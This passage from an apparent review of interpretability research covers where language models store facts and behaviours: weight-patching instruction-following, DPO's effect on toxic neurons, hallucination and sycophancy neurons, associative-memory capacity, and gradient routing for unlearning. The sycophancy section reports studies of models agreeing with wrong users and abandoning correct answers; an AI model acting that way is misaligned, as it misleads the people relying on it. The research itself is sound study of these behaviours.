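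The main pattern held on all three datasets, including the one that contradicted real film casts. It also held when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each article. However, each route was weaker on its own in that experiment, and also after gentler training that mixed in ordinary text. The routes may therefore work separately partly because of intensive training on templates.

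### Transplanting single heads and neurons

A new fact has a correct next token, but following an instruction such as "write in capital letters" affects a whole response. To score a component's contribution to this kind of behaviour, Sun and colleagues used an internal target direction instead of a token. They ran an instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference in the residual stream r at a fixed position:

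v = average of [r(with instruction) − r(without instruction)]

They chose the layer at which adding v to the base model best restored the behaviour, which was in the middle-to-late part of the network. F(M) is then the similarity between v and the residual stream of model M at that point. The score of a head or neuron c is the share of the gap that its weights close when transplanted into the base model:

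score(c) = average of [F(base with c transplanted) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the component scores 0.2.

For a neuron, the transplant includes the gate weights, the input weights and the output vector. For a head, it includes only the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the same key and value matrices. The transplant therefore omits any changes to the head's value matrix, and may understate the head's role as a source.

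Testing every neuron in Llama 2 13B took about 20 days of computing. The researchers therefore also used a first-order approximation, which multiplies the change in each weight θₚ by the gradient of F in the base model:

change in F ≈ Σₚ Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ

This took 28 seconds. The two methods' top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 49% in the 13B model, so in larger models the approximation is better for choosing candidate neurons than for ranking them.

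The results suggest three stages. Neurons in early layers signal that an instruction applies, attention heads in middle layers gather and route that signal, and neurons in later layers turn it into output. When the task was to write in capitals, ablating a few of the middle heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, and much less than restoring the early neurons did. Ablating the early neurons had little effect up to a point, after which performance collapsed, so scores for single neurons probably understate their combined effect.

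To connect the first two stages, Sun and colleagues traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. On average, about 35% of the neurons traced for each head were also among the top neurons from weight patching. Some overlap is expected because the tracing method and the approximate version of weight patching both multiply the same weight changes by gradients.

The target direction also limits what the method can find. Weights in layers after the chosen one can't affect F, so the researchers measured the later stage by how close the next-token distribution came to the tuned model's. They studied only six kinds of instruction because the directions for the others in their benchmark were too weak. The stages recurred across the six, but the components only partly overlapped. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one kind of instruction usually helped most with that kind.

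Within the MLPs, training seems to have changed what neurons respond to more than what they write. Ranking neurons by their gate weights or input weights alone reproduced much of the full ranking, while ranking them by their output vectors alone did much worse. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for new associations. Writing to the gate and input matrices stored 911 bits for each point lost on a word-prediction benchmark, compared with 210 for the down-projection, the matrix that ROME edits. This measures where new information can be written with the least loss in word prediction, which may not be where ordinary training puts it.

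### The size of a weight change is a poor guide

A simpler method is to look for the weights that changed most. Sun and colleagues report that instruction tuning changed MLPs more than attention. This fits their account, but a large change may have little to do with the behaviour in question.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, tested this with larger grafts. They studied six groups of models with 3–14 billion parameters. Each group had a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained version. They measured how similar the activations in each part of the network were to those elsewhere, then chose the span of neighbouring layers in each group where this pattern differed most between the base and reasoning-trained versions. The spans covered 15–35% of the layers, and their location had almost no correlation with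 the size of the weight changes (median −0.014).

Copying a span from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned one raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on the mathematics problems used to find the span. On two other problem sets, the average gains were 4.2 and 5.1 points, although two of the six models got slightly worse on one of those sets. After the copying, the models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after copying equally wide spans that didn't overlap the original one. Copying the original span also gave better results than copying equally wide spans from where the weights had changed most, in all 18 comparisons.

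The grafted models tended to write longer solutions, but making the original models continue for longer didn't consistently reproduce the gains. The experiment covers whole layers, so it can't show whether attention or MLPs are responsible.

### Toxic output vectors that training left in place

Toxic language is the best-known example of a behaviour that training suppresses. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer of GPT-2 medium, which gave a toxic direction w. They then selected the 128 MLP output vectors (which they call value vectors) closest in direction to w. Many of these promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

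They next applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the preferred one while discouraging large departures from the original model. Training on 24,576 pairs reduced toxicity to 0.208. Yet every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic output vectors were practically unchanged. These vectors were activated less because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that trigger them. DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them, so the model could still produce toxic text if they became active again.

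Many of the earlier output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the stream. This happens because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training changes its output vector by −0.02 along some direction. Its contribution along that direction then changes by (−0.1) × (−0.02) = +0.002. A thousand such neurons together shift the stream by 2, although each has barely changed.

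Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity depends on the toxic neurons. In each of four models, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxic direction to their average values after DPO, leaving the rest of the original model unchanged. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Lower activation of toxic neurons therefore explains part of the reduction in GPT-2, but only a small part in Llama and Gemma.

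To account for the rest, they considered every neuron's contribution to the toxic direction, aₙ(vₙ · w). A neuron whose output vector points towards toxicity contributes less when its activation falls, and one whose vector points away contributes less when its activation rises. For example, if vₙ · w is −0.5 and the activation rises from −0.10 to −0.06, the contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.03. The neurons fall into four groups, according to the direction of their output vector and the sign of their initial activation. The table shows the toxicity scores after patching all four groups.

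| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The result in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because patching the four groups was almost bound to lower toxicity. Together they contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of all neurons, and leave out those whose contribution rose.

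In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, without using the activations after DPO. They chose the direction of each change from the neuron's output vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the generated text overlapped less with reference text. Since very small changes spread over many neurons were enough, a short list of neurons is unlikely to explain DPO's effect.

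### Neurons tied to hallucination

Comparing a tuned model with its base version can also show whether a behaviour predates the tuning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this for hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron they measured the length of its contribution relative to the whole MLP output:

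|aₙ| ‖vₙ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers, with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero. This left fewer than 0.1% of neurons with positive weights. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier judged 83.6% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the six models tested more compliant, for instance more likely to accept false premises or to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

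The same classifiers predicted wrong answers in the base models better than chance, and in most of the models instruction tuning had changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of the average neuron. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons arise in pretraining. The classifiers' performance on the base models supports this. The smaller weight changes don't show that tuning left the behaviour unchanged, because DPO changed how strongly the toxic neurons fired while hardly changing their weights.

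In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a replication study, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a few neurons can predict wrong answers but cast doubt on which neurons those are. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier of this kind keeps one more or less arbitrarily. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced noticeably different selections, and no neuron was selected for all three question datasets.

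The causal effect was also small. Suppressing nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activations also lowered it slightly. If the neurons were producing the wrong answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but Cavus and colleagues take the drop under suppression as confirmation of a causal role.

The classifiers also transfer poorly between very different tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained them separately on six domains in five models. AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the domains included moral judgements, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't necessarily a hallucination.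 The classifiers transferred better between sets of factual questions in the other two studies, so the selected neurons may track something about factual recall rather than error in general.

### Neurons and heads tied to sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, also seems to respond to changes in a few neurons. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), doubling the activations of ten MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B made the model correct 72% of false premises instead of 44%, on 50 prompts not used to choose the neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reduced sycophancy in a Gemma model by fine-tuning selected MLP neurons and freezing everything else. Training those neurons was therefore enough to change the behaviour, but showing that the choice of neurons matters would require training the same number of random neurons just as thoroughly, as Wang and Veitch did with attention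 heads.

Other studies give attention heads a larger role. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a small set of heads is sufficient to produce sycophancy in four models. In Qwen2.5-72B, some MLP layers promoted agreement and others opposed it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that classifiers could detect sycophancy in Gemma 3 from MLP activations with up to 97.3% accuracy, but that only a few individual heads carried a strong signal. The paper concludes that the signal is more concentrated in attention. That comparison favours heads, because the researchers tested them one at a time but tested each MLP as a whole layer. Heads that are sufficient for sycophancy may also only pass on signals from elsewhere in the model. Transplanting their weights from a sycophantic model into its base version could test this.

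## Models built so that the place of storage is known

Nobody knows in advance which parameters of an ordinary language model hold a fact, so a localisation method's result can't be checked against a known location. Researchers can build models where the location is known by writing facts into an MLP, by controlling which parameters each training text can change, or by designing an architecture in which an MLP can receive only one kind of information. However, most of these models are small or unusual.

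### Storing many facts in the same weights

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix. Suppose each subject x has a vector eₓ and a different answer with vector uₓ, all of length one. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

M = Σₓ uₓ eₓᵀ

Multiplying it by the vector of one subject gives

M eₓ = uₓ + Σ (e_y · eₓ) u_y, summed over all other subjects y

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so each of the other facts adds roughly 1/d, with a random sign, to the score of a given wrong answer. For N facts, the total is typically about √N/d in size. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the right answer scores about 1 and a typical wrong answer scores within about 0.1 of zero.

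The memory therefore works until N is close to d², the number of entries in the matrix, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved this and a similar result for MLPs in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) restates their condition for the matrix as d² being much larger than N(log N)⁴. Perpendicular vectors would avoid interference altogether, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d of them.

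Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, came closer to the theoretical limit with a gated MLP that needs no training. Its m neurons have activations

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The down-projection stores each fact i as a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ:

B = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

For an input z, the MLP then outputs approximately Σᵢ (kᵢ · z)² vᵢ. Squaring reduces an overlap of 0.1 with the wrong key to 0.01, while an overlap of 1 with the right key stays at 1.

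The decoding margin of a fact is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. For F facts with keys and values in random directions, Garcia and colleagues show that

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The number of parameters W is proportional to md, so the margin is positive once W exceeds some multiple of F log F. Solving for F gives

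F = Θ(W / log W)

which means that the number of facts grows at the same rate as W / log W, up to constant factors. No memory can grow faster if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because choosing one of F answers takes log₂ F bits and the model has to do this F times. But the construction reaches this limit only when one counts parameters as exact real numbers. With limited precision, it needs more bits than the minimum by a further logarithmic factor.

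In this design, every fact contributes to the output vectors of almost every neuron. An MLP with a separate neuron for each fact would need at least 2d parameters per fact, which is thousands in a large model, while the shared memory needs a number per fact proportional to log F. Spreading facts over many neurons therefore saves many parameters when a model has to memorise a lot, so a short list of "knowledge neurons" is unlikely to be complete.

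Trained MLPs may not store facts in the same way as the MLPs Garcia and colleagues constructed. MLPs trained by gradient descent stored the same number of facts with 6–10 times fewer parameters than the best constructed ones, so training finds a more efficient arrangement. The paper's title refers to a theorem that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this kind, after a correction for correlations between its activations. But the theorem is an algebraic identity that holds for any sufficiently large and varied set of inputs, whether or not training stored anything about them, so it can't be used to find out which facts a trained MLP contains.

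### Why a stored fact may not be retrievable

In a transformer, the MLP rarely receives the exact key. An attention head that attends mainly to "France" also gives some weight to other tokens, which adds their vectors to the MLP's input. Suppose an MLP scores "Paris" 1.00 and "Rome" 0.98 when it receives the exact key for France. The MLP has stored the fact, but with a margin of only 0.02. If noise can change the gap between the scores by 0.1, the model will sometimes answer "Rome", whereas a margin of 0.3 would prevent this.

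A memory's tolerance for noise depends on its margin and its Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly. Garcia and colleagues tested the role of the margin by inserting trained MLPs of different widths into a one-layer transformer and freezing both. The MLP stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer answered accurately only once the margin was well above zero. The noise grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt.

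An earlier paper from the same group, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), found a trade-off between storing facts and using them. Rescaling the embeddings to spread them out let an MLP store more facts, but it also made the MLP more sensitive to small changes in its input, and the transformer retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. An unlearning edit, for example, might lower a fact's margin without removing it.

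### The swap test

A transformer trained around a fact-storing MLP might store the facts in its attention weights instead of using the MLP. To test for this, Dugan and colleagues built an MLP that stored one set of facts, froze it inside a one-layer transformer, and trained the rest of the model to recall those facts. Each prompt contained one key among meaningless tokens, and the model had to output the matching value. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored different values for the same keys, without further training. If the model outputs the new values, it must be getting them from the MLP.

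The model gave the new answers more than 99% of the time, both with constructed MLPs and with ones trained by gradient descent. To achieve this, the researchers made four changes to the standard transformer:

- The transformer and the MLP shared the same embeddings.
- The model had no residual connections.
- The normalisation before the MLP stayed frozen.
- The value and output matrices of the attention layer stayed frozen at the identity matrix, so attention could only average the vectors it attended to.

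Dugan and colleagues report that these changes are sufficient, but not that all of them are necessary. The second and fourth largely determine in advance where answers are stored. Without residual connections, information cannot bypass the MLP, and with identity matrices, the OV circuit cannot store an answer. The test shows that a transformer can learn to use a replaceable memory, but in an ordinary model information can also bypass the MLP or be stored in the OV circuit.

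Swapping can also edit facts. On synthetic sentences about books and their authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a new MLP. The edited model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether it produces the new facts, still does so when the prompt is paraphrased, and keeps other facts unchanged. The best conventional method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%. Swapping had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had trained the model around a separate memory and had a complete list of what that memory should contain. Nobody has such a list for an MLP in a pretrained model, which also does many things besides storing facts.

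*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention can learn to use a fixed memory from very few examples. A one-layer model was given two people paired with, for example, their birthplaces, and had to infer the relation and apply it to a third person. The facts were stored in a frozen MLP, and fine-tuning changed only how the model attended to different positions. As few as eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. A similar attention pattern appeared when the MLP had learned its facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly improve a model's answers without changing the weights that store the facts, and comparing the weights before and after would then show changes in attention.

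### Facts can also be in attention

Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention layer or its MLP. In their task, a prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. In the attention-only solution, one set of OV matrices maps "France" to the sum of everything associated with it, such as its capital and its president, and another maps "capital" to the sum of all capitals. "Paris" appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This is the same additive motif as in Pythia-2.8B.

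In the second solution, the OV matrices copy the subject and relation unchanged, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer. Both solutions need a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, and enough attention capacity to pick out the subject and relation.

The researchers trained models of many shapes to see whether this held in practice. The number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total parameters. On a task with 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could move parameters from the MLP to attention and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as attention remained above a minimum size. The models had a single layer and each subject was one token, so the experiment doesn't cover how a model combines the tokens of a name like "Michael Jordan" into one representation.

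Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with deeper models. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to predict the details as well as it did. A birth date, for instance, had 67,200 possible values, so it carried about 16 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one birth date for every eight parameters.

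Models with MLPs a quarter of the usual size, or with no MLPs at all, also stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a parameter in attention can store as much as one in an MLP. In these models, MLPs of the usual size hold two thirds of each block's parameters, so removing them without changing the width or depth cuts the blocks' capacity to about a third.

MLPs mattered more when each fact appeared only 100 times. The full model stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLPs reduced this by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size still made little difference. Gated MLPs were up to 1.3 times worse than ordinary ones. MLPs therefore seem to help a model learn facts quickly, so ordinary training could put more facts in the MLPs even though attention has room for them. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test where a model with both components stores its facts.

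They do mention an experiment, left out of the paper, in which removing the last layer of models close to full capacity could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They compare the model to a safe with a combination lock. As with other ablations, though, the loss doesn't show that the layer stored everything that disappeared.

### Training that assigns a location

Researchers can also choose a storage site and train the model to use it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced gradient routing, a method that controls which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. It blocks or reduces some gradients depending on the data, but the model still uses all its parameters to make predictions.

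Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for predicting the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6–18. The tokens whose unembedding vectors aligned best with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. They call this absorption. Once a region contains something useful for a topic, the model also uses it on related text, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere.

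Absorption is useful for removing knowledge when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and routed those about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of these stories had labels, routing and deletion removed the topic more effectively than filtering, which means training without the labelled stories. When all of them had labels, filtering was the method most robust to retraining. The routed model also became worse at predicting other stories.

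They also routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The neurons had clearly become important for much more than virology, probably because ordinary text could still change them during training. After a little more training on ordinary text and then on two of the biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. So some of the removal was specific to biology, but this became visible only after the retraining.

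*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, which reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for an unwanted topic. Text labelled as belonging to that topic can change only those parameters. For some of the ordinary text, the model runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so it learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

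They applied this to biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At any given loss on other topics, the method left the model with a higher loss on biology than filtering did. General learning was about 5–6% less efficient than in normal training. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted how much biology text the model needed to match one that had never lost the topic. They included RMU for comparison, which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its representations of unwanted text.

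| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Relearning therefore took about as long as learning biology from scratch, which is good evidence that most of the knowledge was in the deleted parameters. Some of the resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers compared it with less-trained filtered models that had the same general loss, its later relearning matched that of the model trained without biology articles.

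Absorption also seems strong with this method. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

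Assigning a location doesn't always work this well. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used gradient masking to put memorised passages in separate MLP neurons. The model was worse than a standard one before the researchers deleted anything, and deleting the neurons did more damage to general performance the longer the model had trained. One difference is that in this setup non-repeated text could change only the other neurons, whereas in selective gradient masking most text can change the whole model. Memorised passages may also be harder to separate from general language skills than a subject like biology is.

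These methods show where training can put knowledge, but they don't show where ordinary training puts it. They could still help with ordinary models by providing a test for tools such as causal tracing and searches for knowledge neurons. If a tool failed to find the reserved parameters in a model like the Wikipedia one, there would be little reason to trust it where the answer is unknown.

### Memory separated from context

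In a standard transformer, an MLP's input depends on everything that attention has brought in, so it is hard to say what the MLP is looking up. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed this dependence. Every MLP in their models receives the original embedding of the current token, x₀, instead of the residual stream r:

r′ = r + Attention(r) + MLP(x₀)

In each layer, the MLP's output for a given token is now the same wherever that token appears. One can therefore compute it once for each token and layer, store the results in a table, and run the model without the MLPs. For the version with 1 billion parameters, which has 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the table holds about 3 million vectors.

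The table gives each MLP's exact contribution for each token. Tokens with similar meanings, such as personal names or places, tended to activate similar neurons. Reducing the MLPs' contribution affected knowledge-retrieval tasks more than reasoning tasks, which fits the view of MLPs as a store of facts.

But the design limits the MLPs to a simple kind of memory. The entry for "Jordan" is the same after "Michael" as in a sentence about the Middle East, so anything specific to the basketball player must come from attention. The MLPs also can't add two numbers or compare two years, which MLPs in ordinary models do. These restrictions reduce performance, so Jaiswal and colleagues propose a second design, Flex-MemoryLLM, which gives some of the MLP parameters access to context again to close the gap with ordinary models.

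DeepSeek's Engram (2026) adds a lookup memory to a transformer alongside its ordinary layers. It looks up short sequences of tokens instead of single ones, so a name like "Michael Jordan" can have its own entry. The current residual stream controls how much of the retrieved vector the model uses. A fact isn't guaranteed to be stored in the memory, since the ordinary layers can learn it too.

### Sparse weights

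OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) constrain the connections between parts of the model rather than where knowledge is stored. Most of the weights are zero during training, so each neuron or attention channel interacts with only a few others. The researchers then removed every part the model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

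With so few connections, a person can follow a whole computation from input to output, which is rarely possible with the circuits of ordinary models. Such a circuit shows one way a transformer can perform the task. An ordinary model is not trained to keep its connections few, so it may use a different method or spread the same one over many more weights. Sparse models are also much less efficient to train, so it is difficult to build one that stores as much knowledge as a current language model.
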